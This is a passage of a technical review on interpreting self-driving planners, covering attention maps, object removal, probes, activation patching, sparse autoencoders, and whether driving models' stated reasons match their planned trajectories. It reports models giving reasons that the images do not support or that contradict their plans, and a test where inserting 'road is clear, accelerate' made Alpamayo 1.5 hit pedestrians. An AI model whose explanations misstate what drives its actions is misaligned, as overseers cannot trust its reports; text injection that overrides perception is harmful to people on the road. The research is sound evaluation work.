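Some of the blobs may have failed for other reasons. The left and right lane markings can each be enough to keep a car in its lane, so masking only one may change nothing. The paper also describes the effect of masking in two ways, as a change in the network's output and as a loss of accuracy. In a test based on accuracy, a blob would fail if masking it brought the steering closer to the human driver's, even if the steering changed a lot.

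### Attention compared with removal in PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran a much larger comparison, using PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes from two CARLA towns. They counted an object as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed or path by more than the noise from reordering the object list. They then checked whether the last, sum and rollout methods picked out the same objects.

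Attention scores have no natural cutoff between relevant and irrelevant objects, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop. They ranked the objects from highest to lowest score and found the first one whose score was more than $\beta$ times the next object's. They counted that object and every object ranked above it as relevant.

The last-layer weights had the lowest recall (the share of relevant objects flagged) and the lowest precision (the share of flagged objects that were relevant) at every threshold. Rollout had higher precision than the sum, because multiplying the layers favours objects that get high weights throughout the network, but lower recall, because the sum also picks up objects that get a high weight in only a few heads.

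The table gives the sum method's results. "One lane" means one lane in each direction.

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object (%) | Recall, two relevant objects (%) | Precision, one object flagged (%) | Precision, two objects flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, straight | 98.3 | no such scenes | 27.9 | 25.8 |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5 | 48.6 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| One lane, intersection | 85.5 | 48.1 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
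| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 47.3 |

The recall figures use $\beta = 1.1$ and the precision figures use $\beta = 2.0$. These are the best thresholds for each measure, so no single threshold achieves both sets of figures.

Attention identified the relevant object most reliably on simple roads, where it is nearly always the car directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to the expert that PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate, which sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of the object in front. The planner therefore learned to use information from the car ahead, but that car affects the plan only in some scenes, such as when it is slower than the self-driving car. In other scenes, as with Kim and Canny's bushes, the planner may still have to use the car's token to determine that there is no reason to slow down.

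At intersections, this tendency can make the method miss the object that matters. In one scene, it flagged a car directly ahead that was already leaving the intersection but missed one crossing the self-driving car's path. Deleting the crossing car changed the plan, but deleting the flagged one did not.

How the researchers combined the weights may have contributed to such misses. Each object's score adds up the attention from 22 output tokens, of which 20 describe the path and only two set the speed. An object that affects only the speed could therefore rank too low.

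### How much of the mismatch is due to the test?

The rule for flagging objects may explain most of the low recall, just under 50%, when there are two relevant objects. The table applies the rule to two invented scenes.

| Attention scores | Flagged at $\beta = 1.1$ | Flagged at $\beta = 2.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | first object | first two objects |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | first object | none |

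At the threshold used for recall, the rule flags only the top-scoring object unless the next score is within about 10% of the top score. When two objects are relevant and only one is flagged, recall can't exceed 50%. If the rule flagged exactly one object in each of these scenes, that object was one of the two relevant ones 95% to 97% of the time. The second relevant object may often have ranked second.

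Precision also has a ceiling. Straight one-lane roads have at most one relevant object, so flagging two there could never give a precision above 50%. Many scenes may have had no relevant object, so anything flagged in them would be a false positive. If only 30% of scenes had a relevant object and the rule flagged one object in every scene, even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 30%. Attention weights add up to 1, so some token always gets the largest weight, even when no object affects the plan.

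Removing an object is also an imperfect reference for whether the planner relied on it. Removal misses an object's effect when another object has the same effect, as when two approaching cars each block a turn. It also misses effects below the noise floor. For example, if the car ahead makes PlanT 2.0 plan to drive 1.5 metres per second slower, the change is below the floor, so flagging that car counts as a false positive for attention even though the planner relied on it. Such cases could be common on straight roads, where attention so often picks the car ahead. Noise can also make an irrelevant object count as relevant, and attention is then wrongly penalised for not flagging it.

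More removals could settle many of these cases. A tester could delete the three objects with the highest attention scores in every combination, which takes seven edited runs, then repeat the runs with the list in different orders to average out the noise. This would show which apparent false positives were real effects. It would still miss an object like the crossing car if its score was too low to make the top three.

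Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how sharply removal and attention scores separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones. In scenes where all three attention methods had found every relevant object, the researchers divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant objects. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for removal than for attention. The comparison favored removal because removal scores had defined which objects were relevant.

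### Driving with only the most attended vehicle

An earlier study of the first PlanT reached a more favourable conclusion. In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) summed each vehicle's attention weights over all heads and layers, then let the rule-based expert see only the vehicle with the highest total at each moment. The expert achieved 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it saw only the nearest vehicle.

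PlanT's attention depended on more than which car was closest. When the self-driving car was merging, PlanT gave the highest weight to vehicles approaching from behind. In another scene, it gave more weight to a distant vehicle that the car would have hit without braking than to two nearby vehicles that were pulling away. In one of the failures, it attended to a vehicle close behind the car, and the expert missed the vehicle that mattered.

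The two studies differ mainly in what they count as an error. The expert brakes for only one vehicle at a time, so showing it one well-chosen vehicle is usually enough. If no vehicle matters, showing the expert a harmless one doesn't hurt its driving, but Lusvarghi and Gozalvez would count that vehicle as a false positive. The 2022 result is therefore consistent with high recall for a single relevant object and low precision. The studies also used different simulated traffic and different versions of the planner.

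The 2022 test also used PlanT only to supply the ranking, not to drive. The score therefore shows that its attention usually found the vehicle the expert needed to avoid, but not that PlanT's own plan depended on that vehicle.

Renz and colleagues also tested a ranking based on removing vehicles, which gave the expert 82.8% of its normal score. That ranking came from a different planner, PlanCNN, which receives the scene as an image drawn from above, so the result doesn't show that attention is better than removal. PlanCNN may have relied on less useful vehicles, and removing one vehicle at a time may have missed those that mattered when another vehicle was enough to cause the same decision.

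### Scoring whole objects in a photograph

Saliency maps of photographs often spread over several objects, so a viewer can't tell which of two pedestrians mattered. PixelSHAP, described in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025), gives each object a single score. Goldshmidt masks objects alone and in random combinations, asks a vision-language model the same question about each masked image, and measures how similar the answer is to the original one. Each object's score estimates its Shapley value, the average change the object makes to that similarity across combinations. Because it changes the image, PixelSHAP is an intervention method, although its output looks like a saliency map.

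Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP on everyday photographs. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a question and named the object needed to answer it. The table shows how often PixelSHAP ranked that object first when GPT-4o also answered the questions, and how much masking the top-ranked object changed the answer.

| Mask | Correct object ranked first (%) | Drop in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline of the object | 57.6 | 24.8 |
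| Rectangle around the object | 53.2 | 30.3 |
| Rectangle that leaves other objects visible | 60.6 | 27.6 |

Covering an object with a plain rectangle changed the answers most but identified the correct object least often, probably because the rectangle also hid parts of neighbouring objects. A mask that follows the object's exact outline can leave a recognisable silhouette. Simply choosing the object nearest the centre was correct 37.5% of the time.

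PixelSHAP explains a written answer, which may stay the same when a planned trajectory changes. To apply it to a planner, a tester would need to measure the distance between plans instead of the similarity between answers. According to *What Do They See?*, Goldshmidt later applied PixelSHAP to traffic scenes using blacked-out masks.

### Maps of camera-based planners

Many recent papers on driving networks still present maps without an intervention to check them. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model using Integrated Gradients across seven camera views, and finds that one version's maps tend to be more concentrated around key objects. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) measures how much attention falls on traffic objects and treats a higher value as verification that pretraining taught its planner about these objects. The results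 for PlanT 2.0 suggest caution, because a planner can give an object a high weight without changing its plan. Erasing the highlighted objects, and equally large objects outside the highlighted areas, would test both claims.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, make the map by hiding parts of the scene and measuring how the driving plan changes. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and search for those that best meet two conditions: the plan stays close to the original when only these regions are visible, and it changes a lot when they are hidden. The first condition can also identify objects that are each enough to produce the same plan. Removing objects one at a time would miss these, because the remaining ones would keep the plan the same.

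They compared their search with RISE and with EAGLE, a slower and more thorough search, on three planners. The insertion score measures how quickly the original plan returns as regions reappear in order of importance, so higher is better. The deletion score measures how much of the plan survives as regions disappear in that order, so lower is better. These are the results for UniAD:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Time per scene (minutes) |
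|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.74 | 0.34 | 26 |
| EAGLE | 0.88 | 0.15 | 106 |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues' search | 0.78 | 0.15 | 21 |

The comparison favours the two searches because they use the same masks as the scores and optimise much the same quantities. It includes no gradient or attention maps. Many of the test inputs are missing most of the image, so the planner may also be responding to how unfamiliar they look.

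Yang, Liu and colleagues then asked whether the shape of a map could warn of a bad plan, regardless of which objects it highlights. They measured how concentrated each map was overall, within each camera view and across the six cameras. Given one plan that leads to a collision and one that doesn't, they could use these three measures to identify the riskier plan about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the number and layout of visible objects instead, they were right only 55% to 64% of the time. Plans that depended on a few small regions tended to be riskier. However, the method takes 21 minutes per scene for UniAD, which is far too slow to warn a moving car.

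## Does information found inside the network affect the plan?

Attention and saliency maps score parts of the input, whereas a probe estimates a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, from the network's internal activations. The simplest probe is linear. If $a$ is the vector of activations at one point in the network, the probe's estimate is

$$\hat f = w^\top a + b$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the estimate matches the true distance in a set of recorded scenes. The driving network stays the same.

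### Present but not used

Suppose planners A and B each have only two internal values: $a_1$, the distance to the car ahead in tens of metres, and $a_2$, the planner's own speed. The probe $\hat f = 10a_1$ gives the exact distance in metres for both planners. Planner A sets its planned speed to $a_2$, so the distance has no effect on its plan. Planner B sets its planned speed to $2.5a_1$, so its plan depends only on the distance.

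A probe may also use values that are merely correlated with the distance. Cars in dense traffic drive slowly and close together, so a probe could partly predict the distance from $a_2$. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe gives it a large weight but changing the direction hardly affects the network's output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which then need further tests.

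Information can also be present in a form that the planner can't yet use. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) studied ORION, a vision-language-action model that passes its whole plan to a trajectory generator in a single token. After the first of 32 layers, a probe on this token correctly identified which of six navigation commands applied in 97.7% of frames, compared with 16.7% by chance. The researchers also fed the token from each layer to ORION's trajectory generator. It took until layer 15 to achieve half of the total reduction in trajectory error, and the error was lowest (2.11 metres) after the last layer.

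The 97.7% may be slightly too high, because frames from the same route could appear in both the training and the test data. The generator also receives the true command separately and uses it to choose between candidate trajectories. ORION's plan could therefore follow the command even if the generator did not use the command information in the token.

### Erasing, patching and steering

To find out whether the plan depends on a quantity, a tester has to change the activations and run the rest of the network. Erasure removes the quantity, for example by setting it to its average. Patching replaces it with its value from another run, and steering raises or lowers it by a chosen amount. The table shows the results of these tests on the two invented planners when each is driving at 10 metres per second and the car ahead is 10 metres away.

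| Test | $a_1$ | Planner A's speed (m/s) | Planner B's speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Erase (set to an average of 30 metres) | 3 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Patch (from a run with the car 40 metres away) | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Steer (add 1) | 2 | 10 | 5 |

In a real network, the distance is usually spread over many values, so the tester changes the activations $a$ along the probe's direction $w$. If $w$ has length 1, then $a-(w^\top a)w$ erases everything along that direction, and $a+\alpha w$ steers the activations by moving them $\alpha$ along it. The distance may still be recoverable from other directions after one is erased, so the tester should check by training a new probe on the altered activations. Like zeroing an object token, these changes can also give the network activations it never normally receives.

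Scene interventions provide natural pairs of runs for patching. The tester runs the network on a street with a pedestrian and on the same street without one. In another run without the pedestrian, the tester replaces the activations at one layer and position with those from the run with the pedestrian. If $M$ is the planned speed, the effect of patching layer $\ell$ is

$$M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{pedestrian}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{no pedestrian}})$$

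following the definition in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). If the planned speed falls, the copied activations were enough to cause the slowing. If it stays the same, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can copy correlated information along with the intended quantity, and recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. With edited photographs, the two runs also differ in the traces of the edit, so patching can transfer the response to those traces too.

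*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) shifted a model's activations along directions found with probes. For one image, the shift changed which of a truck's blinkers the model described as lit. The model evidently used that direction when writing its description, but the test did not involve a driving plan.

### Finding features without labels

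A probe can test only for quantities that the tester has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for candidate quantities without labels. It is a small network that approximates an activation vector $x$ as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training brings $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. The tester then guesses what a feature represents by looking at the scenes where it is most active.

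In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a planner that uses a single front camera and was trained on Waymo data. The planner starts with a token made from the car's last four seconds of motion and its route intent (straight, left or right). Four transformer blocks add information from the image to this token. The planner then turns the final token into 50 candidate trajectories and chooses one. The autoencoder splits the final token into 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at once.

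Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each frame to its most active group recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy. But the planner makes the token partly from the route intent, so this result mainly shows that the token still contains one of its inputs. In addition, most frames show straight driving, so always guessing "straight" would be correct 78% to 89% of the time, a range implied by the accuracies for the three intents (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right).

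To measure the image's contribution, the researchers ran 9,000 images with every combination of the three intents and two motion histories, one stopped and one moving at about 6 metres per second. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. Intent and past motion, separately and together, explained 67.0%. These shares depend on the chosen inputs, and the image might explain more in ordinary driving, where the intent is nearly always the same. A feature can also vary a lot without affecting the plan.

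### From a red light to the brakes

Gagvani and colleagues then edited the camera images with an AI image editor while keeping the intent and past motion fixed. They turned 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, and added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. In one scene, a red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop, and in another, an added stop sign shortened the planned trajectory. They present these as examples and give no average effect. Some edits failed, including one that added a stop sign but warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Without sham edits, we can't tell how much of the change in the features came from traces left by the editing.

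For the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, the researchers compared how much the edit changed the feature with how much the planned braking changed when they raised the feature directly. The two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172.

The correlation of 0.172 is weak. A feature's response to the edit accounts for only 3% of the variation in its effect on braking, and a study would need about 130 independent features to distinguish a correlation this small from zero at the usual 5% level. The 61% agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because chance agreement can exceed 50%. If 70% of the features rose after the edits and 70% increased braking when raised, 58% would agree in sign by chance.

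The plan did change in some examples, so the weak match doesn't show that the planner ignores red lights. The researchers raised each feature in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, and it may act differently in the edited scenes or in combination with other features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes another possible reason for the weak match. An autoencoder's encoder detects a feature while its decoder generates the corresponding activations, so a feature could detect red lights well but have little effect on the plan when raised. Copying each feature's value from the red-light run into the green-light run would measure its contribution more directly.

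Some individual features clearly affect the plan. Raising one of them increased braking in all 64 scenes. But a feature that tends to be active when the car brakes doesn't necessarily cause braking. For 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues compared each feature's ordinary correlation with a property of the plan to the effect of raising that feature. The table shows how often the correlation predicted the direction of the effect, and how closely the two were correlated across features.

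| Property of the plan | Direction predicted correctly (%) | Correlation across features |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7 | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7 | 0.43 |
| Curvature | 40.3 | −0.29 |

For curvature, the ordinary correlation pointed in the wrong direction more often than not.

### Switching features off

*Driving the Wrong Way* applied sparse autoencoders to GTRS, a planner that scores candidate trajectories separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. Some features were active when there was a car ahead. Replacing these features' values with their averages changed the collision scores, as expected, but also the score for obeying traffic lights. The paper suggests that the planner learned to associate a close car ahead with traffic lights because the two often occur together.

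This may be a real shortcut, but the paper divides each feature's influence on a score by the largest influence on that score. So even a tiny effect can look important if the others are smaller. Changing the colour of the light while keeping the car ahead in place would show how much the planner relies on each.

The researchers also set three apparently harmful features to zero. The planner's overall score on NAVSIM rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. Its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so part of the improvement may have come from driving less far. Setting three random features that are active equally often to zero would show whether the choice of features mattered. Part of the gain also offset the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496.

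### What changed inside Alpamayo 1?

*What Do They See?* also measured how much erasing each object changed Alpamayo 1's internal activations at each layer, again using 1 minus the cosine similarity. At the position of the erased object, this difference stayed flat through roughly the first 15 of the language model's 36 layers. After that, it rose to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. At the last token, the difference peaked in layers 20 to 25 and then shrank. Its median was only 0.0002 at the point where the language model passes its output to the trajectory generator.

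The researchers sorted the removals into four groups by whether the change in this last token and the change in the output were each above or below their medians.

| | Large output change (%) | Small output change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large change in last token | 33.0 | 16.9 |
| Small change in last token | 16.9 | 33.1 |

They suggest that when only the last token changed a lot, information about the removal reached that token but had little effect on the planned drive. When only the output changed a lot, they suggest that the object's influence bypassed the last token.

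However, a median splits the removals in half, so the two groups of 16.9% must be the same size whatever the network does, and so must the other two, apart from rounding. The table's only independent result is therefore that the two changes were both large or both small in 66% of removals, compared with 50% if they were unrelated.

"Output change" here means the change in the best trajectory's error relative to the human driver, not how far the plan moved, so some plans in the "small output change" column may have moved a lot. Random variation between sampled trajectories could also produce a large output change without a matching change in the last token.

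The internal measure is also limited because it ignores changes in a vector's length and doesn't account for which directions the trajectory generator uses. A small change in a direction the generator uses can affect the trajectory more than a large change elsewhere. *What Do They See?* acknowledges that its measures can't identify which computations caused a change in the output. Copying the last token's activations from one run into the other would test whether an object's influence bypasses that token.

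The researchers also converted the activations into word probabilities to try to read object names from them. Erasing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001. They conclude that the model doesn't represent objects as named categories. But a failed readout is weak evidence that information is missing, because a trained probe might still find it.

### Probes and scene changes in the same network

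In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes and removed vehicles to study driving policies that receive a list of vehicles and a map. Their probes predicted which cell of an 8-by-8 grid a vehicle would occupy 1 to 4 seconds later. The probe's signal for the area around the self-driving car rose clearly only in the last second before a collision. When the researchers removed all other vehicles, the policies left the road more often and made less progress, although the driving should have become easier. The researchers did not check whether the vehicles that the probe decodes best are also the ones whose removal most affects the driving.

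They also steered the activations for other vehicles to change those vehicles' predicted positions. The self-driving car's plan, which they decoded with a second probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for the third. This shows that the change spread to other activations, but they did not measure whether it affected the car's steering or braking. Steering the activations towards random positions also changed the decoded plan in some examples, but they did not report how often.

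Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. A linear probe on the network's visual activations distinguished the two with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet when the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away, the network's planned path hit it in every scene, although most plans at 8 metres did brake almost to a stop.

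They found a similar pattern in closed loop, using reconstructed drives in which the car ahead either drove on or stopped. In the 24 drives where avoiding the stopped car required braking, the network slowed by about 2 metres per second more than when the car ahead drove on, but in 13 of them this was not enough to avoid hitting it.

To test whether the activations contained enough information to avoid the obstacle, the researchers trained a small model to estimate the obstacle's position from them. They used this estimate to push the trajectory generator away from the obstacle, without retraining the driving network. In CARLA scenes at new locations, the share of planned trajectories that hit the obstacle fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. When they used the obstacle's exact position instead of the estimate, the share fell to 6.0%. Most of the information needed to avoid the obstacle was therefore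 in Alpamayo 1.5's activations, but the unmodified network made too little use of it.

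## Do the reasons a driving model gives match what moves it?

A vision-language-action model may write "slow down for the pedestrian" and then plan a trajectory that slows down. The sentence explains the plan only if the scene determines the stated reason and the stated reason influences the trajectory. Given images and other inputs $x$, the model writes a reason $c = g(x)$ and then plans a trajectory $f(x, c)$. The plan can therefore respond to the pedestrian directly through $x$, without using the sentence.

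NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that the reasons its driving model gives should directly shape the car's trajectory, and that people could then read them as explanations or use them for safety checks while the car drives.

### From the scene to the stated reason

To test the first link, a tester changes the scene and lets the model write a new reason. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. When a model named an object, they erased that object from every camera view that showed it. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 (also known as Alpamayo 1) and 104 for AutoVLA.

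The new reasons no longer cited the erased objects, which is unsurprising because the researchers had discarded every edit that left the object recognisable. But the new trajectories did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet it planned nearly the same trajectory. The researchers inspected the results by hand and gave no rate, so the frequency of such mismatches is unknown.

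Reasons can be wrong in unedited scenes too. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand and judged 50 of them unreliable. In 43 cases, the reason included something the images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

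Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, added hazards instead of removing objects. Google's Gemini model painted dangers such as a fire or a falling cyclist into 66 German street scenes, then judged the responses. Alpamayo 1.5 gave a reason appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of scenes and planned an appropriate trajectory in 15.4%. In 4.6%, about three scenes, both were appropriate and the reason correctly explained the manoeuvre. If the two were independent, both would be appropriate in 2.6% of scenes, or about two, so the test is too small to show a link between them. The rates may also be low partly because the painted images are unlike the model's training data.

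### From the stated reason to the trajectory

For the second link, the KAIST researchers kept the images fixed and changed the text before the model planned. They deleted the reason, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, swapped in a decision from another scene, or negated the decision with a fixed template. They also had a language model rewrite it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because a model may respond to any change of wording, they used a paraphrase with the same meaning as a control. The effect of an edit is

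$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

where $D$ is the average displacement between two plans and $a_{\text{own}}$ is the plan that follows the model's own reason. The table gives the effects in metres. The last column is the response to blank cameras, which serves as a scale.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Negated | Rewritten | Blank cameras |
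|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing or meaningless text than to any change of meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 did the opposite. Deleting its reason moved the plan barely more than paraphrasing it did, but all three changes of meaning had a clear effect, the largest being 19.46% of the response to blank cameras.

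*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the plan changes to match the new text, which a displacement alone doesn't show. It inserted reasons while the car drove along an empty road in the CARLA simulator. Inserting a model's own reason changed nothing, so the insertion procedure itself did not affect the plan. When the inserted reason mentioned a car ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover 0.39 metres less in the next 2 seconds. Mentioning a pedestrian shortened the planned distance by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres.

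These small effects added up in closed loop. After 5.9 seconds with the imaginary car in its text, Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 20.1 metres less than without it. An effect that looks weak in a single plan, as in the KAIST study, can therefore become important over a drive. In open loop, the effects were three to five times weaker on Alpamayo-R1 than on Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewards plans for matching their reasons, which only Alpamayo 1.5 received.

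ORION also responded to inserted text, but not to its meaning. Inserting one of its own reasons for braking shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, concluded instead that Alpamayo 1.5 never uses its reasons to plan. They inserted five contradictory reasons, including an emergency stop and a left turn, into one scene at a green light, and the planned trajectories stayed close together. But they judged the trajectories by eye from plots of that single scene, where a shift of 0.4 metres would be hard to see, so the measurements from the other two studies are stronger evidence.

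### Is it a problem if the text has little effect?

Suppose a tester can set the image and the sentence separately. The table gives the planned speeds of two invented models.

| Image | Sentence | Model A (m/s) | Model B (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | "Slow down for the pedestrian" | 2 | 2 |
| Pedestrian ahead | "The road is clear" | 2 | 8 |
| Empty road | "Slow down for the pedestrian" | 8 | 2 |
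| Empty road | "The road is clear" | 8 | 8 |

Model A plans from the image regardless of the sentence it writes, while model B plans from its sentence. A test that erases the pedestrian and lets each model write a new sentence can't distinguish the two, because it compares only the first and last rows.

Model A brakes for the pedestrian even when its stated reason is wrong, so a weak response to edited text is not unsafe in itself. But the stated reason is a poor explanation, because replacing it with a completely different one would leave the plan unchanged. Model B's stated reason does explain its plan, but a false reason makes the model drive at a pedestrian.

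Alpamayo 1.5 seems to fall between the two. It plans much the same without any reason, so the images and its other inputs are usually enough. But a false reason can still change the plan. Nguyen and colleagues tested the combination in the second row by placing obstacles on the road in the CARLA simulator and inserting "road is clear, accelerate" at every step. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four drives and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a stationary car, which is larger and easier to see. Without the inserted text, it stopped for every obstacle. Because Alpamayo 1.5 learned from real images, it may rely on text more in CARLA than on a real road.

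### Does the car go the way the model says?

The KAIST researchers also compared unedited reasons with the plans that followed them. In scenes where a model's reason included a move to the left or right, they checked whether the planned trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's plan matched the direction in its reason in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's plan matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected from guessing.

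Changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text had little effect on its plans, so the high agreement between the two does not show that the text steers the car. The text and the plan may both follow the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, ORION's stated intention to speed up or slow down also usually matched its plan, although the meaning of its text had no effect on the plan.

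The endpoint rule may partly explain Alpamayo's low agreement. Many of Alpamayo's reasons describe a "nudge", a small move within the lane. If the car nudges right to pass a truck and then returns to the middle of the lane, its endpoint barely reflects the nudge. Bends are a bigger problem, because a car that follows its lane for a distance $d$ on a bend of radius $R$ ends up about $d^2/(2R)$ to the side of its original heading. At 10 metres per second, a 6.4-second plan covers 64 metres, so a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the endpoint 4.1 metres to the left. A car that nudges half a metre to the right still ends 3.6 metres to the left, which the rule counts as a contradiction.

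Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used language models to detect mismatches between Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and plans. Given only the planned positions, the language models had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62. Adding positions relative to the lane raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82. People judged the 100 pairs with reliable reasons and found that the plan matched the reason in 74. Those pairs include easy cases such as staying in lane, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 71 of 155, but it suggests that the endpoint rule exaggerates the mismatch.

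The mismatches still matter for safety. Seven of the 26 plans that did not match a reliable reason were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did.

A tester could avoid the problem with bends by inserting "nudge left" and "nudge right" into the same scene and comparing the two plans. The bend affects both plans equally, so any consistent sideways difference would come from the text.

### The decoupling hypothesis

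A year before the KAIST study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the reasons such models give are a by-product of training and do not determine the plan. The paper calls this the reasoning–planning decoupling hypothesis. To test it, the researchers trained versions of a model on about 50,000 real driving scenes, leaving out different parts of the data. The full version received images and a text description of the car's motion and route, and learned to write a reason before its plan. The scores are for 3 seconds of driving, and higher is better.

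| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Without reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Without reasons or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Without the motion and route text | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The KAIST researchers object that these comparisons involve differently trained models, so they can't show whether any one model's plan depends on its reason. This is true of the table, but Song and colleagues also edited the reason given by a single trained model. They replaced the decision in it with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. They don't report how far the plans moved, and the plans could have changed more than the scores suggest.

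In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also changed direction, but in every case they inspected, the model's stated reason still supported the original direction.

The hypothesis fits these models, but they drove just as well without images, like the camera-free Ego-MLP on nuScenes. A reason based on the images could hardly improve their plans. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to inserted reasons, so the hypothesis does not hold for every driving model.

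### What do the developers say?

In the *Alpamayo-R1* paper, NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning made reasons and actions 37% more consistent. The public version of Alpamayo-R1 that the KAIST researchers tested did not have this training, but Alpamayo 1.5 did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more strongly to changes of meaning, which suggests that the training had some effect.

Two NVIDIA researchers, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), have since argued in *Lost in Fog* that a change in the stated reason is a useful warning sign. They added noise, fog or lighting changes to the camera images of 1,996 drives. When this changed Alpamayo-R1's stated reason, the plan shifted 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same (21.8 metres against 4.1). These distances combine all 64 planned positions and correspond to roughly 2.7 and 0.5 metres per position. The altered images may have changed both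 the reason and the plan, so a monitor could use this pattern even if the reason had no influence on the plan.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that the model's trajectory error was 11.8% lower on average when it wrote a reason than when they cut the text off after one token. Writing a reason may help the model plan. But they acknowledge that cutting off the text changes more than just the reasoning, and they did not test replacing the reason with filler of the same length.

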